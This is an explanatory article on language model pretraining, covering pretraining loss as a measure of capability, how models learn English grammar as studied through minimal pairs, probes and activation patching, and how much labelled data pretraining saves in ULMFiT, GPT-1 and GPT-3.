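A bigger limitation is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns afterwards. OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models' score rose from 126 to 153 on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Kaplan likewise notes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

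Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this effect in 19 models with downloadable weights, all trained to reason before answering. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points per year of release date, about half as fast as the best open models improved. Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers, and the result was much the same whether the test text was code or web pages. It may not hold for the leading closed models, which Ivanov could not test.

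Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute, but warns that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test text, even though the model could still be very capable. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

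### What a base model does with a request

A base model continues a request as it would any other text, so it can produce different kinds of reply on different runs. Given "How do I reset my router?", it might write clear instructions, a list of related questions, or a comment from someone with the same problem. Even after a good answer, it may keep going and make up the next customer's question.

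A user can get an answer from a model by writing several questions with correct answers and then adding a new question, which makes an answer the likely continuation. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 was right 64.3% of the time without examples and 71.2% with them. The examples did not change its parameters, so it must already have been able to answer the extra questions. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and the later stages as letting it use that knowledge.

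The training target is whatever the author wrote, so a lower loss does not by itself make a model follow instructions. Suppose a web page shows the homework of a child who is struggling with multiplication, and one line reads "7 × 8 = 54". During training, "54" counts as the correct token. If earlier lines contain similar mistakes, a very good model will predict another one, and a model that confidently predicts "56" will have a higher loss on that line. But someone who asks a chatbot what 7 × 8 is should get 56, however many mistakes the conversation already contains.

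## How does predicting words teach a model grammar?

Grammar helps to predict the next token, so a model learns a good deal of it from pretraining text, even though nobody marks the subjects and verbs.

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must be "are" to match the subject, "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun might give "is" a probability of 20% and "are" 4%, so its loss on "are" would be 3.2 nats. If it matched the verb to "keys" instead and the two probabilities swapped, the loss would be 1.6 nats.

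After "The keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb from its vector at "cabinet", the last word it has read. Only attention can move the information that "keys" is plural to that position. When "are" follows a phrase like this, the training step tends to increase the attention weight on the earlier plural noun and to make the plural easier to read from that noun's vector. The same changes help with "The dogs near the fence were" and millions of other sentences, so they build up over training.

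The noun nearest the verb is often its subject, as in "The keys are", so a model can get many verbs right by matching each one to the nearest noun. A better rule helps only when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

Grammar can also affect predictions much later in a text. John Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food." A model that connects "was" with "chef" would predict that the chef will buy ingredients and go back to the restaurant, while one that connects "was" with "the store" would predict that the chef will try another store.

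However, a model could get many of these predictions right by remembering common phrases, so researchers have developed several ways to test what it has learned.

### Minimal pairs

One test uses minimal pairs, which are two almost identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. For example, "Many girls insulted themselves" is grammatical, but "Many girls insulted herself" is not. Researchers calculate the probability the model gives to each whole sentence, and the model passes if the grammatical one is more probable. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

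The test works on a base model that cannot follow instructions. The two sentences need to match closely because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are.

The best-known collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt and colleagues, 2019). It contains 67 types of pair covering 12 areas of English grammar. Linguists wrote templates, software filled them in to make 1,000 pairs of each type, and crowdworkers' judgements confirmed the labels. To score a sentence with BERT, which fills in gaps, researchers hide each word in turn and add up the log-probabilities it gives the hidden words.

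*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles about what transformers learn of syntax, the part of grammar that governs how words combine. Across the articles with BLiMP results, the average score was 72%. The median score was above 85% in every category of agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject. The best model equalled or beat human scores in 7 of the 11 categories the review compares.

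Models did worse where syntax depends on meaning, with median scores below 75% in six categories. One of these covers words such as "ever", which usually need a negative, so "Nobody has ever complained" is grammatical but "Somebody has ever complained" is not. Another covers questions that English does not allow, such as "What did Ann meet the man who bought?" Agreement is probably easier because it comes up in almost every sentence and usually shows in a word's ending. To judge "ever", a model has to work out which part of the sentence the negative applies to.

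These scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, because the review only includes articles collected up to July 2025 and 58% of its results concern BERT and its variants. Larger models and models trained on more text generally scored higher, so current models would probably do better.

The review's evidence is also mostly about English, the only language tested in 69% of the articles. Graichen and colleagues compared accuracy across 113 languages, which they grouped into levels by how much digital text and software each language has. Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each level. We would expect this if models learn grammar from examples, since they have fewer examples in languages with little text online.

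*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing implausible sentences with little variety in structure. A model might pass 1,000 pairs from one template and fail when the same rule applies in a more complicated sentence. Models did surprisingly well on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words the reader can fill in, but BLiMP tests only a few cases of it, and the errors in them may be easy to spot.

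### Finding a sentence's structure in the vectors

Minimal pairs test only the model's output. To find out what its vectors contain, researchers train a second, smaller model, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from those vectors. They leave the language model unchanged.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole sentence structures. Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree, in which each word connects to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" connects directly to "was", so the distance between them is 1. "Store" is next to "was", but in the tree it is four steps away, through "to", "ran" and "chef".

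The probe tries to recover these distances from the vectors:

distance between words i and j = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's vectors for the two words, and B is a table of numbers that the probe learns. The double bars mean the length of a vector. Multiplying by B picks out the parts of the vectors that relate to syntax and ignores the rest, such as most of a word's meaning. Training adjusts B to make this total as small as possible over all pairs of words:

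sum of | tree distance − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

The total for each sentence is divided by the square of its length so that long sentences do not dominate. The correct trees come from the Penn Treebank, so the experiment needs hand-made labels even though pretraining does not.

Squared distances can add up along the tree. Suppose that B places "was" at (0, 0, 0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "ran" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1, 1, 1). Each step along the tree goes in a new direction, so the squared distance from "was" to "store" is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, as in the tree, while the ordinary distance is only 2. Hewitt reports that squared distances worked considerably better in practice.

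Software draws a tree for a new sentence by linking the words so that the total distance between linked words is as small as possible. According to the website Oliver's Notes, this method recovered 79.8% of the correct connections from the seventh layer of the smaller version of BERT and 82.5% from the fifteenth layer of the larger one. A second probe estimated each word's depth in the tree, which indicates the direction of each connection.

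Hewitt and Manning found such structure in BERT and in ELMo, an earlier language model, but not in the simpler representations they used for comparison. The trees contained mistakes that no ordinary parser (a program that works out sentence structure) would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb. But in a few example sentences, the subject and verb were close together in the tree even though several other nouns came between them in the sentence.

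Most studies find syntax easiest to read from the middle layers. Some researchers have described BERT as a pipeline that handles simple properties in its lower layers and more complex ones higher up. Graichen and colleagues favour a picture in which these stages overlap, because studies rarely find that syntax is absent outside the middle layers.

### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe can score well without finding any grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label the vector for "walk" as a verb. The probe may have memorised the word, in which case it would also label "walk" as a verb in "a long walk".

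Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might always be an adverb and "table" always a preposition. They relabel the text with these tags and train the same kind of probe on it. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The useful figure is the difference between the two scores:

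selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

A probe that scores 95% on real tags and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% score is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which only multiply and add, were more selective than small neural network probes with similar accuracy.

The random-tag control has its own problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74% on random tags and 94% on real ones. These scores made the probe look unselective, but another test in the paper suggested that it was selective. The paper questions the assumption that a model's vectors cannot help with random tags. A vector usually identifies its word, which is enough to look up the word's random tag. A high score on random tags may therefore show that the probe is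 good at reading the vectors.

The design of the probe affects the result too. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a simple parser of the same size, trained on the same vectors. In English, the parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the correct connections. BERT's vectors therefore contain more information about sentence structure than Hewitt and Manning's distances capture, and a probe's score is a poor measure of the exact amount.

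A more basic limitation is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. In the review, 85% of 147 studies with probes recovered syntactic information. Their success rate was much the same for every area of grammar, but models' performance differed a lot between areas. If a successful probe meant that a model had mastered a rule, probe success and model performance should have varied together. The 85% may also be too high because researchers are more likely to publish positive results.

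### Changing the number of a verb

Researchers can find out what a model uses to make predictions by changing something inside it and seeing whether its predictions change. Only 19% of the studies in the review did this.

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studied Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "executive" and "executives". The next word should be "has" after the singular subject and "have" after the plural.

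The researchers ran the model on the singular sentence and saved its internal values. Then they ran it on the plural sentence, but replaced the value at one point inside the model with the saved one. If this made the model more likely to predict "has", that point must carry information about the subject's number. Repeating this technique, called activation patching, across the model shows where the information goes.

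In the early layers, the information about whether the subject was singular or plural was at the subject itself. Around layer 13, attention moved it to the end of the unfinished sentence, where the model predicts the verb. One attention head (one of the sets of query, key and value tables that a layer uses in parallel) did most of the moving. Its output differed between singular and plural subjects mainly along a single direction, so it represented the subject's grammatical number almost as a single value on a scale.

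A neuron, one unit in the small network that follows attention, then took this value as input. The neuron was positive after a plural subject, which made "are" and "were" more probable, and negative after a singular subject, which made "is", "has" and "was" more probable. Other heads and neurons also contributed, and one head made the wrong verb more probable.

The same head had the same function in Spanish. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction turned plural verbs into singular ones. The most probable words other than verbs stayed mostly the same, which suggests that the change mainly affected number.

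This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it links a particular value inside the model to the verb it predicts. Two other Gemma models had a similar head, although in one the English direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only when the subject was plural. English and Spanish are fairly closely related, and all three models come from the same family, so other models may handle agreement differently.

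### When grammar appears in training

Pretraining loss usually falls smoothly, but some abilities appear suddenly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models from scratch and measured during training how well certain attention heads picked out grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object.

Between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, the loss dropped steeply. At the start of the drop, the heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically connected words. Scores on BLiMP jumped soon afterwards.

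One change coming before another does not prove that it caused it, so Chen and colleagues also changed the training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically connected words

A positive λ penalises this kind of attention, and a negative λ rewards it. A parser supplied the connections. The results after 100,000 steps were:

| Attention to connected words | Prediction loss | BLiMP score |
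|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With the penalty in place throughout, neither jump clearly appeared and the model finished with weaker grammar. This kind of attention therefore seems to help BERT learn grammar. But 67% is still well above chance, so the model must have learned some grammar in another way.

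Rewarding attention that followed linguists' groupings of words did not improve the model's grammar and made it much worse at predicting words. Those groupings apparently aren't always the most useful ones for prediction, and a model that has to follow them may make less use of other information. This may explain why briefly penalizing such attention at the start of training helped slightly, although the benefit faded with longer training.

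Models that predict the next token go through phases too. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It compared their predictions with simple counts of word sequences in the training data.

Early in training, the models' predictions mostly followed how common each word was. They then came to resemble counts of two-word sequences, then of three-, four- and five-word sequences, the longest that Michaelov and colleagues tested. The order was the same in transformers and two other model designs, so it probably comes from the task of predicting text.

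The phases matter for choosing the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are". Someone who knew only two-word counts would see "cabinet" and choose "is". Five-word counts could give the right verb without any rule of grammar if "keys to the cabinet are" was in the training data. They wouldn't help with "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are", because "keys" is too far from the verb.

Three simple measures (how common a word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to the context) explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions at the peak, and at least half at all times after the earliest steps. Most published text follows the rules of grammar, so a model that had learned those rules would also make predictions that match the counts fairly well. The figures therefore don't show that half of what a model does is counting.

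To test whether a model has learned grammatical rules or only memorized phrases, researchers can compare how it does on sentences whose key phrase was in the training data and on sentences whose key phrase was not. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) did this with small models of 35 million to 130 million parameters in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. (Grokking is a delay between fitting the training examples and handling new ones.) For each BLiMP pair, they found the shortest phrase that contained both the error and the words needed to judge it. Then they searched the training text for that exact phrase, in either its correct or its incorrect form.

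In five types of pair, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on phrases that had appeared in the training text. The delay for unseen phrases was short for one kind of subject–verb agreement and longer for irregular verb forms. The team also divided the pairs at random 1,000 times and compared the delays, to check that the original division had not produced the difference by chance.

The models seem to have learned particular phrases first and a more general pattern later. But the five types are a small selection of BLiMP's 67. The team left out types that the models learned very early or never learned well, and types where the delay was not statistically significant. A sixth type, the agreement of words such as "this" and "these" with nouns, met the other conditions but showed no delay.

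Even a fully trained model may rely partly on familiar words. Graichen and colleagues note that models are often less accurate on agreement when sentences contain rare or invented words, though such words should make no difference to someone who knows the rule.

The timing also depends on how researchers measure grammar. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on early versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model (*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, 2026). A probe could tell positive from negative sentences by step 2,000, but could not detect errors such as "She handed finished the report" until step 6,000, after roughly 13 billion tokens. Muckatira and colleagues' models passed grammar tests within about 200 million tokens, but those tests compared the probabilities of two sentences and were chosen partly because the models could pass them.

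### Grammatical sentences and probable sentences

Pretraining teaches a model which text is probable, and an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, give the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table." This mistake is common, so a good model of real text should give the sentence some probability. A grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole may be much rarer.

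Minimal pairs avoid most of this problem because their two sentences have nearly the same meaning. But they don't show whether a model can classify a single sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical. Some linguists argue that language models have no notion of grammar apart from probability.

Wang and colleagues used a linear probe to look for a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a language model. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and old books and used software to damage a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. "Have you been reading Spencer?" became "you reading Spencer Have been?" The probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the model's vector at the end of each sentence. No person had to label the sentences, but the labels were slightly unreliable. When a language model checked a sample, it classified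 about 94% of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical.

The team then tested the probe on sentences that people had written or judged, where the errors were far subtler. It separated good sentences from bad ones better than the models' own probabilities did. But when both sentences were grammatical and only one made sense, the probabilities did better. The probe had apparently learned something closer to grammar than to general plausibility.

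It also worked in languages it had not been trained on. The figures below, for Gemma 2 9B, are the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Language | Probability | Probe trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
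| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

On minimal pairs in Dutch, however, probability picked out the grammatical sentence 86% of the time and the probe 84%. Probability is a good guide to grammaticality when two sentences are otherwise the same, but a poor one when they are about different things.

The probe's scores were only weakly to moderately related to probability, so the models' vectors seem to contain information about grammar that is separate from probability. Like other probes, this one cannot show that the models use that information. Even in the best results above, the probe ranks about one pair in six wrongly, so it falls well short of full knowledge of the rules.

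### Learning from as much text as a child

Many linguists, most famously Noam Chomsky, have argued that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with some constraints on what a language can be like. Language models have no grammar built in, but they don't disprove this argument, because they usually train on far more language than a child could encounter. The BabyLM dataset, built to resemble the language available to an English-speaking child, has about 100 million words. Olmo 3 trained on tens of thousands of times as much text.

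BabyLM is also the name of a competition to train models on this smaller amount of text, and BLiMP is one of its tests. The dataset includes speech to children, conversations, film subtitles, books and simple encyclopaedia articles.

The studies of timing differ on how much text a model needs. Muckatira and colleagues' models learned five types of pair from about twice as many tokens as BabyLM has words. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each step used 256 passages of 512 tokens, so BERT had processed about 2.6 billion tokens, some of them more than once, before its grammar improved sharply. BERT may have needed so many partly because it learns from only 15% of the tokens in each pass.

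A model that learned all of English grammar from 100 million words would show that this much text can be enough without built-in grammar, but not that children learn the same way. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because children can see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak, while the model has only text. BLiMP's templates are narrow, so a high score on it would not prove that a model had learned all the grammar a child knows.

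### Impossible languages

Chomsky and others have also argued that language models tell us little about human language because they could learn an impossible language as easily as a human one. An impossible language breaks the patterns that all human languages seem to share. It might form a question by reversing the sentence, or put a verb's ending four words after the verb. Human grammar depends on how words group together, not on counting them in this way.

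Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered an English dataset by shuffling words, reversing them or moving verb markers, and trained a separate GPT-2 model (a small OpenAI model from 2019) from scratch on each version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, so they appeared to have some preference for human-like languages.

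The experiment used only English and one type of model. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) repeated it with eight more languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and reached the opposite conclusion. According to its subtitle, language models "fail to distinguish the possible from the impossible".

Information theory helps explain why the result depends so much on how the text is changed. If a fixed, reversible rule rearranges each sentence, the new text contains exactly as much information as the old, so a perfect predictor would predict both equally well. Any difference in a real model's performance comes from how hard the rule is for it to learn. A random shuffle, by contrast, makes the word order unpredictable, so no model could do as well on it as on English.

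Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tried similar changes on larger models. The table shows how much perplexity increased compared with ordinary English, so a figure near zero means the model predicted the altered language almost as well.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence reversed | +1.1% | −0.5% | Not reported |
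| Verb marker moved four words later | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |
| Words shuffled by a fixed rule | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Words shuffled at random | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |

For the changes that follow a rule, the gap shrank or stayed close to zero in larger models. The random shuffle remained much harder, as one would expect from information theory, and among Qwen models its gap grew slightly with size.

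Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. The experiment cannot fully support this, because the larger models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before the team fine-tuned them on the altered languages. They may have used what they had learned about English to process the altered text, much as an English speaker can learn to read backwards. Researchers would have to train large models from scratch on the impossible languages to separate the effect of size from that of earlier training.

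## How much labelled data does pretraining save?

Researchers measure the saving by training two models on the same task, one starting from pretrained parameters and the other from random ones ("from scratch"). They can give both models the same labels and compare their accuracy, or add labels for the model trained from scratch until it matches the pretrained one. If the pretrained model does as well with 100 labels as the other does with 1,000, pretraining has cut the labels needed by a factor of ten. The factor depends largely on how many labels the task already has and how closely the task resembles the pretraining text.

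### Film reviews

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) tested pretraining on recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. They pretrained some networks to predict the next word and others to read a whole text and then reproduce it.

Dai and Le ran one of their tests on IMDb, a dataset of film reviews. It has 25,000 reviews labelled positive or negative for training, another 25,000 for testing, and 50,000 that are unlabelled. A network trained from scratch got 13.5% of the test reviews wrong. Pretraining the network to predict the next word cut the error to 7.6%, and pretraining it to reproduce text cut it to 7.2%. Some of this gain came from steadier training, because networks without pretraining often broke down when they were made larger.

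Their second test used about 8,500 labelled sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Pretraining on those sentences alone left the error at 20.3%, but adding 7.9 million unlabelled film reviews from Amazon lowered it to 16.7%. Another team had labelled 215,154 extra phrases for the same task. Of seven methods that used those labels, six had errors above 16.7%, and the best reached 14.6%. The unlabelled reviews therefore made up for most of the missing labels, at a much lower cost.

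Few tasks come with millions of closely related documents, however. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, began with general text instead. Their method, ULMFiT, has three steps:

1. Train a recurrent network to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words.
2. Continue the same training on unlabelled text from the task, such as film reviews.
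3. Add a small classifier on top and train it on the labels.

In the third step, a network can quickly lose what it learned in the first two, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, Howard and Ruder trained only the last layer at first and then added the others one at a time. They also gave each layer a learning rate 2.6 times lower than that of the layer above it.

With 100 labelled IMDb reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 10 times as many. When it also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the second step, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews. On news stories sorted by topic, the factors were 20 without extra unlabelled stories and 50 with them. The paper's abstract gives only the highest of these four figures, 100.

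Hakimi and colleagues paid 8.3 cents per label. At that price, using 100 labels instead of 10,000 would save about $820. The saving is modest for one simple task but larger when experts must do the labelling, and developers can reuse the Wikipedia training for every new task.

Pretraining helps much less when there are plenty of labels. Howard and Ruder compared networks with and without the Wikipedia step on three full datasets:

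| Task | Labelled examples | Error without Wikipedia | Error with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: 6 types | 5,500 | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 25,000 | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| News stories: 4 topics | 120,000 | 5.5% | 5.4% |

*The merits of Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Small Datasets* (van der Burgh and Verberne, 2019) found a similar saving on Dutch book reviews. It compared ULMFiT with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that here worked from word counts. The support vector machine was right 89.2% of the time after training on 15,000 labels. ULMFiT was right at least 89.5% of the time after training on any of ten random samples of 1,600 labels. Not all of this difference is due to pretraining, because the two classifiers have very different designs. With 100 labels, ULMFiT's accuracy varied a lot from one sample to another.

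### GPT-1

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to a transformer, now known as GPT-1, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They did so because unlabelled text is abundant, while labels for any particular task are scarce.

During pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, including adventure, fantasy and romance novels. Books contain long stretches of continuous text, so the model could learn to use information from much earlier in a passage. Another dataset of about the same size would have been less suitable because its sentences were in random order. The model went through the books 100 times, in passages of 512 tokens.

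To fine-tune the model, Radford and colleagues took the vector h from the last layer at the end of the input and multiplied it by a new table of numbers, W:

P(label | text) = softmax(hW)

The vector has 768 numbers, so a task with three possible labels adds only 768 × 3 = 2,304 parameters to the classifier. The rest of the model starts from its pretrained values. Training then adjusts all the parameters together, usually in three passes through the labelled examples, to reduce a combined loss:

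loss = loss on the labels + 0.5 × loss on the next token

The second term keeps the model predicting text while it learns the task. It helped on the larger datasets but not on the smaller ones, and the average score was slightly higher without it.

Many tasks involve more than one piece of text. Earlier researchers had often designed a new network for each of these tasks, but Radford and colleagues rearranged the input instead. For entailment, they joined the two sentences with a marker between them. For a multiple-choice question, they made a separate input for each possible answer, with the passage, the question and that answer. The model scored each input, and softmax turned the scores into probabilities.

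GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of the 12 datasets. It correctly answered 59.0% of questions from English exams for Chinese schools, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier system. It chose the right ending for 86.5% of short stories, compared with 77.6%.

To measure how much of this came from pretraining, the team trained the same transformer from scratch on the labelled data alone. Its average score on eight tasks was 59.9, compared with 74.7 for the pretrained model.

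| Task | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 30.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 18.9 | 45.4 |
| Deciding whether a sentence answers a question | 71.2 | 88.1 |
| Labelling film reviews positive or negative | 84.0 | 91.3 |
| Entailment in varied texts (MultiNLI) | 75.7 | 81.8 |
| Spotting duplicate questions | 65.5 | 70.3 |
| Spotting paraphrases in news | 79.4 | 82.3 |
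| Entailment, small dataset (RTE) | 53.8 | 56.0 |

The first two tasks account for about two-thirds of the difference in the average. On the other six, the gain ranged from 2 to 17 points. Both models used the same labels, so the experiment measures how much accuracy pretraining adds, but not how many labels it replaces.

On RTE, which had only 2,490 labelled examples, GPT-1 scored 56.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. An earlier recurrent network trained on several tasks scored 61.7%. This counts against the argument that pretraining saves labelled data, because pretraining should be especially useful when there are few labels. Radford and colleagues thought that training on several tasks would probably help GPT-1 too, but they had not tried it. Pretraining on fiction may not have taught the model enough of what RTE requires for a few thousand labels to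 make up the difference.

### A formula for the saving

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked for a general rule. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from scratch and others had already learned to predict ordinary text. For each pretrained model, the team worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. The results fitted a simple formula:

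D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, meaning the extra Python that the model trained from scratch would need, in characters.
- D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens.
- α is how strongly D_T depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. A lower value suggests that the two kinds of data are more alike.
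- β is how strongly D_T depends on the size of the model.
- k is a constant that sets the overall scale.

For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. A model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python would therefore give:

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸ characters

Dividing 1.4 × 10⁸ by 300,000 gives a multiplier of about 470, which means that each character of Python is as useful to the pretrained model as about 470 characters would be to a model trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues read a figure of roughly 1,000 off their chart for the same case. The formula is fitted to many models at once, so it can be well off for any one of them.

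With ten times as much Python, D_T would grow by only about 50%, and the multiplier would fall from 470 to about 70. Making the model ten times larger would multiply D_T by about 2.4. For this kind of transfer, that is about the same increase in D_T as collecting 100 times more fine-tuning data would give.

The multiplier also depends on the type of pretraining text. When half of the text was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the example above, these values would raise the multiplier to about 1,800.

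None of these multipliers measures how many human labels pretraining saves, because the Python was unlabelled and the models learned from it by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to supervised learning, and they tested only one target language.

The formula also works only when the target data is scarce. It holds for up to a tenth of the estimated amount of Python a model would need to get within about 1% of the loss it could reach with unlimited data. With more Python, pretraining helps less and can even make the model worse. Models with 1 million parameters trained from scratch on more than 100 million characters did better than pretrained models of the same size.

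Hernandez and colleagues call this effect ossification. Pretraining sets the parameters to values that suit ordinary text, and in a small model they may be hard to move to values that suit Python. A model trained from scratch does not have this problem, and with enough Python it does not need the head start from pretraining. Larger models may behave differently, and better training settings might remove the effect.

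A later study tried to separate the part of the loss that more pretraining can reduce from the part that it cannot. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on five kinds of unlabelled data and fitted this formula:

loss = (A × p^−a + G) × f^−b + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the loss that no amount of data can remove, and A, a and b are constants that depend on the dataset. As p grows, the term with A shrinks towards zero, but G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, does not change. Only more fine-tuning data can reduce the gap's effect.

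For recent mathematics papers, G was 0.17. With unlimited pretraining, increasing the fine-tuning set from 100 to 1,000 data points would lower the loss only from 1.88 to 1.87. For an invented encyclopaedia of fictional people, G was 2.57, and the same increase would lower the loss from 2.00 to 1.64. This makes sense because even unlimited web text would contain no facts about these people. A company with private records or its own rules is in a similar position, so it should spend more of its budget on collecting examples.

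G can be low even when pretraining has taught the model little about the new data. The gap for house cat DNA was only 0.55, probably because the sequence has few patterns that a model could learn from any source. Barnett used one model size and very small fine-tuning sets, so the exact values may not apply to the models companies use today.

### Moving the examples into the prompt

After GPT-1, a developer still needed a labelled dataset for each task, often with thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to remove this requirement. They also worried that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset would learn the dataset's accidental clues, such as the word "nobody" in SNLI's false captions.

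GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. The team described each task in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, sometimes adding solved examples, as in the trivia test discussed earlier.

A prompt with an instruction but no examples is called zero-shot, and one with a single example is called one-shot. A few-shot prompt for GPT-3 usually had between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in its limit of 2,048 tokens. The examples have no effect on the next request unless the user includes them again. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its pretraining.

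They tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, with 32 examples for each task.

| Model | Labelled examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, few-shot | 256 in prompts | 71.8 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 125,000 | 69.0 |
| Best fine-tuned model at the time | Not given | 89.0 |

GPT-3 used almost 500 times fewer labelled examples than BERT-Large, though it was also a far larger model. The best fine-tuned model scored 17 points higher than GPT-3. On RTE, a dataset on which GPT-1 had done poorly, GPT-3 scored 69.0% and BERT-Large 71.7%.

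GPT-3 was particularly weak at comparing two pieces of text. It scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and rewording the prompt did not help much. On a reading test that requires arithmetic and counting, it scored 36.5, compared with 89.1 for the best fine-tuned model.

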